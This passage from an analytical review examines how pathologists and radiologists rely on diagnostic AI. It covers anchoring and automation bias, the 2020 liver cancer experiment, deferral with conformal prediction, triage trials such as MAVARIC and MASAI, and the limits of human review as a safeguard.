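Pathologists surely do anchor on AI estimates. Frei and colleagues found that estimates of tumour cell percentage varied much less as soon as the software's figure appeared. But the weight of 0.44 is probably too high, and even an accurate weight wouldn't show whether the anchoring was a mistake. Rosbach and colleagues cite research that puts the sensible weight for well-meant, independent advice at about 0.5, and the weight people usually give it at about 0.3. General practitioners who used an algorithm to assess cancer risk gave it a weight of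 0.54. If a model's errors are much smaller than the pathologist's, the best weight is well above 0.5.

### Time pressure, experience and confidence

Participants lost a correct answer 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it. The average error in those cases was 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe, but the difference could easily be due to chance, because there were only 19 cases on each side and the errors varied widely. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −4 to 21 points.

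There is better evidence that participants relied more on AI when rushed. The average on the 0-to-1 scale rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference. Some of the increase may come from wavering, since rushed estimates are probably less consistent. A countdown for each image also differs from the time pressure in a hospital, which comes from the number of cases waiting. There, a pathologist can spend less time on easy cases to leave more for the hard ones.

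More experienced participants relied less on AI. The researchers sorted participants into four bands, from under five years' experience to over 15, and reliance fell by 0.06 from each band to the next, or 0.18 from the lowest to the highest. However, only two participants were in the lowest band. Participants who were more confident in their unaided estimates also relied slightly less on AI, by 0.03 for each point on a five-point scale.

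By contrast, reliance on the AI rose by 0.08 with each extra point of confidence in the assisted estimate. The paper suggests that reassurance from AI may lead people to follow it more. It is at least as likely that following the AI made participants more confident, because they rated their confidence after answering, and those who had just moved close to the AI's figure had a reason to feel confident.

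Two other sources suggest that inexperienced readers are more at risk. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* describes young pathologists as the most vulnerable and lists carcinomas that pathologists missed because of AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a radiology experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

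| Experience | Accuracy with correct suggestion | Accuracy with wrong suggestion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These drops combine the harm from wrong suggestions with the loss of help from correct ones. A comparison with unaided readings would isolate the harm. Even so, more than half of the very experienced readers' ratings were wrong when the suggestion was wrong, so experience protects readers only partly, at best.

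### When the model and the reader share a mistake

*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, a companion paper by Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), uses data from the same 28 people to test for false confirmation. The researchers kept only the assisted estimates that were off by more than five points and in which the participant, the AI and the final answer were all wrong in the same direction. In these cases, each extra point between the AI's figure and the participant's own was associated with an extra 0.61 points between the AI's figure and the final answer.

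As the paper acknowledges, this doesn't prove that people favour advice they agree with. A participant who always gives the AI's figure a weight of 0.39, whatever that figure is, would produce exactly the same result, because 61% of the gap between their first estimate and the AI's would always remain.

This also explains the effect of time pressure. The slope fell from 0.65 without the countdown to 0.56 with it, as it would if participants gave the AI fixed weights of 0.35 and 0.44 respectively. The simpler explanation is therefore that rushed participants relied more on the AI, whereas Rosbach and colleagues infer that time pressure weakens confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

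A second analysis compared advice that was close to a participant's wrong estimate with advice that was more than 15 points away.

| | Close advice, also wrong | Distant advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Estimates | 78 | 139 |
| Weight of own estimate | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Weight of AI's figure | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.87 | 3.24 |

The weights seem to show that participants relied more on an AI that shared their mistake. But when two figures are always within 15 points of each other, it is hard to tell from a regression which one the participant followed. The researchers also selected cases unevenly. In the close group, they excluded every case in which the participant avoided the shared error, either by answering nearly correctly or by erring in the other direction. In the distant group, they excluded only the nearly correct answers.

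The difference in confidence is more believable, because people generally feel surer when a second opinion matches their own. Part of the difference may come from easier images, on which people and software tend to agree.

Evidence from diagnosis points the same way but is not conclusive. In the PulmoFoundation trial, pathologists corrected 59% of their unaided errors when the model showed the right label, but only 4 of 86 when the model was also wrong. They would have corrected few of those 86 even without false confirmation, because the cases were hard and the model did not show the right label. Guo and colleagues would have needed a second unaided reading of the same cases to measure the effect of the agreement itself. Outside pathology, Rosbach and colleagues cite a study of doctors assessing the risk of recurring ear infections, in which false confirmation accounted for two-thirds of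 all errors.

Shared mistakes are a particular problem for hospitals that do an extra check when the pathologist and the model disagree, as Articulate Pro did. In the previous section's hypothetical 100 cases, the two disagreed on 19 and were both wrong on another three. Checking every disagreement would miss those three errors, and the pathologist would have signed the reports with the model's agreement as support.

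### The liver cancer experiment of 2020

Much of the concern about wrong advice in pathology goes back to a 2020 study by Kiani, Uyumazturk and colleagues, *Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification*. They asked 11 pathologists at Stanford to distinguish hepatocellular carcinoma from cholangiocarcinoma, the two most common cancers that start in the liver. The distinction matters because a liver transplant is a standard treatment for the first but often unsuitable for the second.

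Each pathologist read the same 80 slides twice, at least two weeks apart, with AI for half of the slides in each session. For an assisted reading, the pathologist cut out and uploaded one or more patches of tumour, and the program returned a probability for each cancer and a heat map. The model was small by today's standards, trained on patches from only 20 slides, and it was right in 84.2% of readings.

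The pathologists were right in 790 of 880 readings without AI (89.8%) and 804 of 880 with it (91.4%), a difference that could be due to chance. Kiani and colleagues found a much clearer effect when they separated correct from incorrect AI predictions. Correct predictions multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 4.3 (95% confidence interval 2.4 to 7.8), and incorrect predictions multiplied them by 0.25 (0.13 to 0.51).

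If a pathologist has an 80% chance of getting a slide right, correct advice from the software would raise that chance to about 94%, and wrong advice would lower it to about 50%. The advice was right five times as often as it was wrong, but the overall gain was small because the pathologists were already likely to be right on most slides.

Wrong advice seemed to do most damage on poorly differentiated tumours, which have lost most of the features of the tissue they came from.

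| Tumours | Without AI, all slides | With correct advice | With wrong advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Well or moderately differentiated | 91.7% | 98.2% | 65.4% |
| Poorly differentiated | 76.0% | 94.7% | 31.0% |

The table exaggerates the harm because the first column includes every slide in the group, while the last includes only slides the model got wrong. Those slides were probably harder for people too. The odds ratios measure the harm more fairly because they compare readings of the same slides with and without AI.

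Pathologists may also have caused some of the model's mistakes. Kiani and colleagues suggest that they may have chosen patches less carefully when they thought the diagnosis was obvious. If a pathologist uploads an unrepresentative patch, the model's answer isn't a fully independent opinion.

The abstract emphasizes that AI significantly improved the accuracy of nine of the 11 pathologists. The other two, who didn't fit the study's experience groups, went from 155 correct readings out of 160 without AI to 149 with it. The result is statistically significant only without these two, and then only barely (p = 0.045), so it deserves little weight.

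In *Artificial Intelligence in Hepatocellular Carcinoma*, Boppana, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2026) still call the experiment one of the clearest demonstrations in liver pathology that AI can both help and harm. That is fair, provided the experiment's odds ratios aren't taken as typical of current software. A newer model may be wrong less often, but its errors are more likely to be on hard cases, and a pathologist who has seen it succeed hundreds of times may be less inclined to question it.

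### Rejecting correct advice

Pathologists can also trust software too little. Rosbach and colleagues found that participants were generally reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first answers, whether or not the suggestions were right. Readers in the Seoul kidney study and the PulmoFoundation trial also rejected many good corrections.

In the PulmoFoundation trial, readers abandoned 12 correct answers after wrong advice from the software and accepted 473 corrections. A warning meant to reduce automation bias would have raised accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points even if it had saved all 12 answers. If it had also made readers reject 12 of the corrections, accuracy would not have changed.

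The balance is different for a weaker model. Kiani and colleagues' model was wrong in about one reading in six, and a warning that made the pathologists more sceptical of it could have prevented many more errors. The balance also depends on the type of mistake. A false alarm may lead only to an extra stain, and *Harnessing artificial intelligence for prostate cancer management* cites a study by Tolkach in which pathologists considered some false alarms useful because the marked areas deserved a closer look. A pathologist who accepts a wrong "benign" result has no marked area to prompt a closer look.

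The same review mentions a small experiment by Meyer in which pathologists were willing to trust AI regardless of its accuracy. If that is typical, the main problem is that pathologists don't adjust their trust to the accuracy of the software they are using, and general advice to trust it more or less won't solve it.

### What might help

Casu proposes five strategies against automation bias, including having pathologists record a diagnosis before they see the AI output, showing how uncertain the output is, explaining the output, and training pathologists on the software's failures. Casu, who trained in anaesthesiology and emergency medicine, co-founded a company that sells AI software to pathology laboratories. The proposals are sensible, but little direct evidence supports any of them in pathology.

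A pathologist who records a diagnosis before seeing the software's answer has something to compare it with, but may still abandon a correct diagnosis when the software is wrong. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* describes a radiography experiment in which participants interpreted each image before seeing any AI output. After they saw it, their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 points among students).

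The experiment had no group that saw the AI output from the start, so the losses might have been larger if participants had not answered first. Answering first may also make people cling to their mistakes. Liu and colleagues found that AI helps more when clinicians see the case and the output together, which is some evidence against answering first. The strongest argument for answering first is that it leaves a record of each unaided diagnosis.

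Showing the model's probability should help a pathologist decide how much weight to give its advice. Suppose a pathologist is 80% sure that a slide is benign, both diagnoses were equally likely before the slide was examined, and the model's errors are unrelated to the pathologist's. If the model gives cancer a probability of 60%, combining the two opinions leaves a 27% chance of cancer. If it gives 95%, the chance is 83%, but a display that shows only "cancer" would look the same in both cases.

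The calculation works only if the model's probabilities are reliable, meaning that 95% of the slides it rates as 95% likely to be cancer are cancer. People also find the calculation hard. The liver program displayed probabilities, and its wrong advice still did a lot of harm, though there was no version without probabilities for comparison. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* recommends confidence scores but says that their effect on training would need a dedicated long-term study.

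General warnings about the software look less promising. They don't help clinicians identify which answers are wrong, and according to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, clinicians reading chest radiographs followed wrong advice even after being told the system was unreliable.

Casu argues that pathologists can challenge a recommendation more easily if they see what it is based on. For example, coloured dots on cells let a pathologist check whether the software has mistaken immune cells for tumour cells. A heat map may be less helpful because it shows where the model found its evidence, but a pathologist may not be able to tell why that area led to a wrong diagnosis.

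Kiani and colleagues and the radiography study used heat maps to explain the AI's advice, while Rosbach and colleagues used dots and example cells. Readers still lost correct answers in all three experiments. None of the experiments compared the same advice with and without explanations, so they can't show that explanations are useless. But Rosbach and colleagues warn that their explanations may have increased trust in the AI, and therefore the bias they were measuring. *Digital pathology and artificial intelligence in breast and gynecologic oncology* adds that a complicated or crowded display can affect stress and the reliability of diagnoses.

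The same review recommends fact sheets that list a model's intended uses, known limitations and performance in different groups of patients. Casu also suggests that pathologists practise on cases where the AI is clearly wrong. This is probably the more useful idea, because it could teach them which kinds of slide the software gets wrong. A pathologist who knows that a program labels crushed immune cells as tumour can ignore its output on those cells and still use it elsewhere.

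The evidence for such training is indirect and comes mainly from Berger and colleagues' reanalysis, in which feedback had a weak advantage. A course made up only of AI failures could also teach pathologists that the software is usually wrong. The practice cases would need to include its successes in realistic proportions, or the course would at least need to state those proportions.

A good test of any of these remedies would assign it to pathologists at random and use mistakes the model actually makes. It would also include a repeat reading without AI, and report both the correct answers lost after wrong advice and the errors corrected after right advice. Such a test would need many readings because accurate models make few mistakes. To show that a remedy cuts the share of lost answers from 35% to 20%, researchers would need about 135 readings per group in which the pathologist had been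 right and the model wrong. The PulmoFoundation trial had 34 such readings in 5,264, and at that rate each group would need about 21,000 assisted readings. Researchers could add extra cases that the model gets wrong, much as Dratsch and colleagues used false suggestions, but pathologists who notice frequent mistakes will probably trust the software less than they would at work.

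## Dividing cases between the model and the pathologist

In assisted reading, a pathologist has to weigh the model's advice in every case. A laboratory can instead assign some cases to the model and the rest to a pathologist.

In deferral, cases where the model's confidence is low go to a pathologist, and the model's diagnosis stands in the rest. Triage is a broader term for sorting cases by how many people will read them, which may be two, one or none. A pathologist still reads every case when the model only assists, but deferral and triage leave some cases with fewer readers or none, so fewer people can catch the model's mistakes.

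### When deferral lowers the error rate

The simplest rule has a single cutoff. The model gives a probability for its preferred diagnosis. If the probability reaches the cutoff, the laboratory reports that diagnosis, and if not, a pathologist reads the case. The overall error rate is

total error = k × m + (1 − k) × p

where k is the share of cases the model keeps, m is the model's error rate on those cases, and p is the pathologist's error rate on the cases the model refers.

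Take the hypothetical model from the first section, which was wrong on 72 of 1,000 biopsies, and suppose a pathologist reading all 1,000 would be wrong on 50. With a certain cutoff, the model keeps 700 biopsies and makes 7 errors (1%). The pathologist reads the other 300 and makes 36 errors (12%). The combined error rate is 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 12%, or 4.3%.

The model mostly refers hard cases, so the pathologist's error rate on them is higher than the 5% average. Using that average would give a total error rate of 2.2%, about half the true figure.

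| Biopsies the model keeps | Model's errors | Pathologist's errors on the rest | Total errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 500 | 3 | 42 | 45 |
| 700 | 7 | 36 | 43 |
| 900 | 35 | 22 | 57 |
| 1,000 | 72 | 0 | 72 |

The pathologist makes the same 36 errors on the 300 referred biopsies whether or not the model handles the others. All the benefit of deferral comes from the 700 biopsies the model keeps, where it makes 7 errors and the pathologist would have made 14. Deferral therefore beats a pathologist who reads everything only if the model is more accurate than the pathologist on the cases it keeps. If the model keeps 900 biopsies, it makes 28 errors on the additional 200, where the pathologist would have made 14, and the advantage disappears.

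At its best, the arrangement makes 43 errors, fewer than the model or the pathologist alone. It therefore achieves complementarity, and nobody has to judge whether to trust the model in a particular case. The calculation assumes that pathologists read hard cases just as well when they no longer see easy ones. They might do better with more time for each case, or worse after a day of only doubtful slides.

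### Conformal prediction

A laboratory still has to choose the cutoff, and a model's stated probabilities are often too high or too low. Conformal prediction sets the cutoff from cases with known diagnoses and limits how often the answer will be wrong. *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction* (*Nature Communications*, 2022) applied the method to pathology. A common version works as follows for a model that separates adenocarcinoma from squamous cell carcinoma of the lung.

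1. The laboratory collects cases that the developers did not use for training, say 99 of them, with known diagnoses.
2. It gives each case a calibration score, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct diagnosis. A confident correct answer scores close to 0 and a confident mistake close to 1.
3. It chooses an acceptable error rate α, say 5%, and sorts the n scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score in position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. With 99 cases, that is the 95th score. Suppose it is 0.62.
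4. For each new case, it lists every diagnosis that would score 0.62 or less, which means every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.38.
5. If the list contains one diagnosis, the laboratory reports it. If it contains both or neither, a pathologist reads the case.

If the model gives adenocarcinoma a probability of 0.90 and squamous cell carcinoma 0.10, the list includes only adenocarcinoma. If the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45, the list includes both, and the case goes to a pathologist.

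The method guarantees that the list will include the correct diagnosis at least 95% of the time, provided the new case comes from the same source as the 99 old ones. The new case's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95. The guarantee holds even for a poor model, which will produce more lists with two diagnoses and refer more cases.

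The 5% error rate applies to all cases, including those that go to a pathologist. Suppose the model lists both diagnoses for 300 of 1,000 new cases, and a pathologist reads those 300. A list with both diagnoses can't be wrong, so if 50 of the 1,000 lists are wrong, all 50 are among the 700 cases that no pathologist reads, an error rate of 7.1%. A laboratory that wants an error rate of at most 5% in unread cases has to set α lower, which usually means referring more cases.

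The 5% error rate is also an average over diagnoses. If one diagnosis makes up 100 of 1,000 cases, 40 of the 50 errors could be among those 100. Calibrating each diagnosis separately prevents this, but requires enough examples of each. The true error rate at a particular laboratory also depends on which cases happen to be chosen for calibration. It could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 10% with 99 calibration cases, or from about 4% to 6% with 999.

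The assumption most likely to fail is that new cases resemble the old ones. A new scanner or a different mix of patients can make it false, sometimes within one hospital. Guo and colleagues used their lung model to predict from the main tumour whether cancer had reached the lymph nodes. The AUC was 0.975 on archived cases from Nanfang Hospital but 0.849 on later patients there, and the model wrongly predicted spread in 95 of 300 patients who had none. A cutoff calibrated on the archived cases would probably have let through many more errors than the guarantee allows.

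### TRUECAM

Conformal prediction can list only the diagnoses the model was trained to make. If those are two lung cancers, the list for a tumour from the breast can't contain the right answer. Vanderbilt Health compares this to a network trained on African mammals that confidently labels a jaguar a leopard.

Researchers at Vanderbilt and in Hong Kong developed TRUECAM partly to deal with such cases. *Nature Biomedical Engineering* published it in June 2026, and the preprint, *Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis* (2025), describes three components that fit around an existing model:

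- A spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process helps to recognise unfamiliar slides. Spectral normalisation limits how far the network can distort the differences between images, so an unusual slide stays far from the training slides. The Gaussian process then makes the model less confident as that distance grows.
- Elimination of ambiguous tiles removes the parts of a slide that are hard to judge.
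- Conformal prediction turns the remaining evidence into a list of possible diagnoses.

The researchers tested TRUECAM with Inception-v3, an older image-recognition network, and with foundation models. They report that with TRUECAM, the models identified the type of lung cancer significantly more accurately and often performed more fairly across demographic groups. According to LabMedica, the tests also included slides from Queen Mary Hospital in Hong Kong and cancers of the breast, brain and kidney, and error rates met the targets set in advance.

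The Hong Kong Polytechnic University (PolyU, 2026) describes these tests as computational experiments. They can measure how often the model is right, but not how often pathologists would misread the cases it refers. A model that refers its hardest cases will also score better on the rest without having improved, so any gain in accuracy should be judged together with the share of cases referred.

Removing ambiguous tiles seems sensible for identifying the type of cancer, since the slide usually contains plenty of tumour. It would be riskier for detecting cancer, because the filter might remove tissue like the tiny doubtful focus in the Articulate Pro biopsy.

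### Skipping the second pathologist

Apart from their crossover trial, Guo and colleagues tested a form of triage on 1,357 consecutive patients at Nanfang Hospital between October 2024 and November 2025. The cases were 250 biopsies, 271 frozen sections and 836 surgical specimens. The pathologists reported every case without seeing the model's predictions, so the study estimates what triage could have saved.

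Under the proposed rule, if the model gives a high enough probability of cancer, the first pathologist can sign the report without review by a second. The paper calls these cases "deferred", which is nearly the opposite of the term's usual meaning. The model also predicts the results of five stains from the standard slide. If it predicts a positive result with high confidence, the pathologist may decide not to order that stain.

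| | Total | Could skip the extra step | Model wrong in those |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Second review of biopsies | 250 | 172 (68.8%) | 0 |
| Second review of frozen sections | 271 | 225 (83.0%) | 2 |
| Stain orders | 726 | 323 (44.5%) | 11 |

Guo and colleagues set only the accuracy targets in advance, although the abstract describes the thresholds as "pre-specified". At least 99% of the cancer predictions and 95% of the stain predictions had to be right. They then chose the lowest threshold that met each target and tested it on the same patients, which tends to make a threshold look better than it is. For biopsies and frozen sections, the chosen threshold was a probability of 0.50, an obvious default, so this probably made little difference. The concern is greater for two of the stains, where the threshold was 0.90.

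The paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 100% to 100% for the biopsy predictions. This is an artefact of bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed cases. If none of those cases is an error, no resample can contain one. A better method is to find the error rate e at which 172 correct predictions in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − e)¹⁷² = 0.05

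The true error rate could plausibly be as high as about 1.7%, so the results can't establish that the 99% target would hold for new patients. Establishing that would take about 300 predictions without an error. For frozen sections, where two of 225 predictions were wrong, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as about 3%.

Cancer was also very common, at 72% of biopsies and 89% of frozen sections. The model wrongly predicted cancer in two of the 31 benign frozen sections. At a hospital where only half of frozen sections show cancer, about 93.5% of its cancer predictions would be correct if sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, well short of 99%. A surgeon who acts on a false cancer prediction may remove more lung than necessary.

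The study also left out 136 of the 386 biopsy patients it screened, mostly because they had no definite diagnosis. Nobody could have scored the model on them, but a working laboratory can't leave such cases out, because it doesn't know in advance which ones will stay unresolved. If none of the 136 had qualified for the quicker route, the share skipping a second review would have been 45%, not 69%. If some had qualified, nobody knows how many of the model's predictions for them would have been right.

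The safeguards are otherwise fairly strong, because a pathologist still signs every report and a cancer the model misses goes through the normal process. The harm from skipping second reviews depends on how often the second pathologist would have corrected the first. Guo and colleagues' results don't show this, because they compared the model only with the final diagnosis. Skipping a review doesn't by itself make any diagnosis more accurate, though pathologists could spend the time on harder cases. Guo and colleagues estimate that the approach would save about 1,350 second reviews of frozen sections a year at Nanfang.

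The case for skipping stains is weaker. Guo and colleagues argue that one wrong prediction matters less because pathologists read the five stains together. But the model makes all five predictions from the same slide, so an unusual tumour could make several of them wrong at once. The pathologist has also already seen that slide, whereas a real stain would add new evidence.

### Leaving cervical slides unread

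Laboratories have been automating cervical screening for much longer. A cytoscreener normally searches a whole slide of cells from the cervix for signs of precancer. By the early 2000s, automated microscopes could pick out the most suspicious areas, and one system could mark slides as needing no human reading.

Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues (2011) tested both uses in *MAVARIC*, with samples from 73,266 women in Greater Manchester. They randomly assigned about a third of the slides to manual reading only, and the rest to both manual and automation-assisted reading. When the two readings differed, the worse result determined the woman's care. The main outcome was detection of CIN2+ (moderate precancerous change or worse), which doctors then treated.

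Assisted reading was 8% less sensitive than manual reading (relative sensitivity 0.92, 95% confidence interval 0.85 to 0.95). Cytoscreeners read 60% to 80% more slides a day with it, but found it more monotonous. In most of the missed cases, the machine had presented the abnormal cells and the person hadn't recognised them. Kitchener and colleagues advised against introducing assisted reading.

The BD FocalPoint system was better at choosing slides that nobody needed to read than at helping people read the others. It marked 22% of slides "no further review", and these contained only 3.1% of the CIN2+ found. The same number of slides picked at random would have contained about 22% of it. Kitchener and colleagues also report that the laboratory would have missed less than 1% of CIN2+ if it had used the option only for routine screening samples.

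Women with negative results went back to routine screening, so the trial's figures leave out any lesion that both the machine and the manual reader missed. The 3.1% is therefore probably a little too low.

MAVARIC's machines predate deep learning, and current software may be more accurate. The slides have also changed, because England and many other countries now test for human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes most cervical cancer, and read cells only from women who test positive. Precancer is much more common in that group, so a laboratory can't assume it could safely leave a fifth of today's slides unread.

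### The MASAI mammography trial

The largest randomised test of AI triage comes from breast screening, where many European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. In Sweden's MASAI trial, AI gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. The radiologists also used the AI to help them spot cancers. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

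*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for 105,915 women. The detection and workload figures below come from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
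| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Screen readings | 44.2% fewer | |

Interval cancers are those diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last screening. They were the main outcome because they include the cancers that screening missed. The ratio between the groups was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The upper limit was just below 1.20, the threshold the investigators had set in advance for accepting AI as no worse. The results are compatible with anything from a fall of about a third in interval cancers to a rise of nearly a fifth.

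The rise in sensitivity is less impressive than it looks, because most of it comes from finding more cancers at screening rather than from reducing interval cancers. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. With AI, that is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. If interval cancers had stayed at 1.76, sensitivity would still have risen to 78.4%. Some of the extra cancers found at screening might have waited harmlessly until the next round, or never caused symptoms. However, sensitivity rose for invasive cancers and not for in-situ ones, so harmless findings are less likely to explain most of the gain.

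The trial is strong evidence that AI can cut second readings in breast screening without an obvious loss of accuracy. The AI group had both triage and the AI's help in spotting cancers, so the trial can't separate their effects. It also didn't test leaving a mammogram unread.

Evidence from mammography screening is an uncertain guide to pathology. Fewer than one in 100 screened women had cancer, compared with most patients in the Nanfang biopsy series. Many tissue cases have only one reader, so there is no second reading to eliminate. A suspicious mammogram leads to more tests, usually including a biopsy, whereas a pathologist's diagnosis can lead straight to surgery.

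Software updates are a problem in both fields. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares two versions of a mammography program on the same cancers. The older version gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and the newer one to 93.5%. This update was an improvement, since fewer cancers would go to a single reader. But a hospital that keeps its old cutoff after an update can't assume it still sends the same cases to a second reader.

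### Reports without a pathologist

Some argue that laboratories should let a model report clear cases without a pathologist. Their best argument, from the 1,000 biopsies, is that if a model makes fewer mistakes than pathologists on those cases, having a pathologist check them may well add more errors than it removes, as it did in the PulmoFoundation crossover trial.

Breast screening offers some support. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that in the ScreenTrustCAD trial, AI alone found about as many cancers as two radiologists (ratio 0.98, 95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04). MAVARIC suggests that a machine can pick out a group of slides in which disease is rare. Leaving those slides unread would free time for difficult cases, and many pathology departments are short of staff.

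Opponents can reply that average accuracy is the wrong test, because the worst failures may be rare and hard to notice. A software fault can affect every similar slide, while a pathologist's bad habit affects only that pathologist's cases, and nobody will notice the fault if no one reads the slides. To show with 95% confidence that a model errs in fewer than one in 1,000 of the cases it handles alone, a laboratory must check about 3,000 of them and find no errors. It may need to repeat this check whenever the scanner, stain or software changes.

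A narrow model can also classify a biopsy correctly and still miss the diagnosis. A lung biopsy without cancer may show tuberculosis, but a program trained to separate benign from malignant tissue has no label for it. Guo and colleagues don't propose autonomous diagnosis even for their model's most confident predictions.

For tissue diagnosis, the opponents have the stronger case at present, because the evidence for removing a second reader is considerably better than for removing the only reader. The screening evidence comes from settings where a missed lesion can often be found at the next round, whereas a benign biopsy report may end the investigation. The crossover trial also tested only narrow, set questions, not full reports.

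A laboratory that did leave cases to a model could have pathologists read a random sample of them, but with small samples they would be slow to notice problems. In the example of 1,000 biopsies, a 5% sample of the 700 cases left to the model is 35 biopsies. At a 1% error rate, pathologists would find an average of about one error in every three samples. If the error rate tripled to 3%, about a third of the samples would still contain no errors.

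## Whether human review works as a safeguard

Guo and colleagues' triage scheme removes the second pathologist, but the first still signs every report. Most plans for AI in tissue diagnosis rely on such a signature. It records who is responsible for the report, but it doesn't ensure that the pathologist looked for the software's mistakes or had any way of finding them.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a proposed framework for high-risk uses, describes human oversight as monitoring a system, detecting wrong output and intervening when necessary. It warns that overseers can fail to notice errors or fail to act on them. In pathology, oversight is effective only if the reviewer

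- can detect the error from the evidence available
- has time to look for it
- has the authority to overrule the software
- keeps the skill to make the diagnosis without it.

Pathologists usually have the authority to overrule the AI, because they already decide what goes into their reports. They may not always have enough time to check its output, because hospitals often buy software to save time, and faster reading can mean less checking.

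Even a careful pathologist can't detect some errors. ArteraAI Prostate estimates the risk that a man's cancer will spread within ten years. A pathologist can check that the slide shows cancer and is the right one to analyse, but can't see a ten-year risk under the microscope. *AI in the Pathology Lab* (2026), an overview by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, reports that among 886 patients, an estimated 28.1% of those in the high-risk category had distant metastases within ten years, against 3.3% in the low-risk category. About 72% of high-risk patients will therefore have no distant metastases after ten years even if the software works as intended, so one patient's outcome can't show that his label was wrong. Finding such errors requires following large groups of patients. The FDA cleared a version for breast cancer in 2026, according to Discoveries in Health Policy (2026), so the problem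 is likely to become more common.

### What review leaves behind

Suppose a model reports 10,000 cases and gets 2% of them wrong, or 200. A pathologist reviews every case and catches 60% of the errors, which leaves 80 wrong reports. But the pathologist will also overrule some of the model's 9,800 correct outputs. If this happens 1% of the time, it adds 98 wrong reports. The total is then 178, which is 22 fewer than without review.

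In general, the share of reports that are wrong after review is

m × (1 − d) + (1 − m) × f

where m is the model's error rate, d is the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and f is the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overrules.

| Model's error rate (m) | Errors caught (d) | Correct outputs overruled (f) | Wrong before review | Wrong after review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
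| 2% | 60% | 0% | 200 | 80 |
| 2% | 60% | 1% | 200 | 178 |
| 2% | 40% | 1% | 200 | 218 |
| 0.5% | 60% | 1% | 50 | 120 |

In the last row, the model makes a quarter as many errors as in the second and the reviewer is just as good, yet review more than doubles the number of errors. If a reviewer catches 60% of the model's errors, review reduces the total only when the reviewer wrongly overrules less than about 1.2% of correct outputs at a model error rate of 2%, or less than about 0.3% at an error rate of 0.5%.

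The readers in the PulmoFoundation trial did much worse than this hypothetical reviewer. They gave the right answer in 26 of the 120 readings where the model was wrong (22%), and a wrong answer in 344 of the 5,144 where it was right (6.7%). But they had no stains, and they were diagnosing the case rather than checking the model. A department that requires a stain or a colleague's opinion before anyone overrules the software should have a much lower f.

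Patients still gain a lot from the review if the 120 errors it catches are missed cancers and most of the 98 errors it introduces are benign biopsies sent for another test.

### Why rare errors are hard to notice

A pathologist who reviews 40 cases a day will encounter about four errors a week if the model is wrong 2% of the time. If the error rate drops to 0.2%, they will encounter about one every two and a half weeks.

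Research on vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something over a long period, suggests that people often miss rare signals. The signals in those experiments were brief, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out, whereas a slide stays on the screen until the reader moves on. But rarity seems to matter for still images too. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, describes a laboratory study in which people missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did and 30% when 1% did. This prevalence effect may occur because people stop searching sooner, because they want stronger evidence before they report a target, or both.

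Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested the effect on radiologists at work. Over nine months, they slipped 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into a hospital's normal screening work under fictitious names. One of 14 radiologists read each mammogram, and none reported recognising a planted case. Even with the extra cases, only about 1% of the mammograms read during screening showed cancer. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a laboratory session, where half showed cancer.

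The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers at work and 12% in the laboratory. The 30% comes from a single reading of each of 50 cancers, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 44%. The two settings also differed in ways other than the proportion of cases with cancer. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation can't explain the result, because the radiologists should have tried harder when they thought the patients were real.

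False alarms were less common at work (20% against 27%), though that difference could be due to chance. If the only change was that the radiologists became stricter about what counts as suspicious, this drop should have raised misses from 12% to about 17%, assuming that their suspicion follows two bell curves of equal width, one for cancers and one for normal mammograms. The rest of the increase in misses suggests that they also searched less thoroughly, or that the planted cases happened to go to weaker readers.

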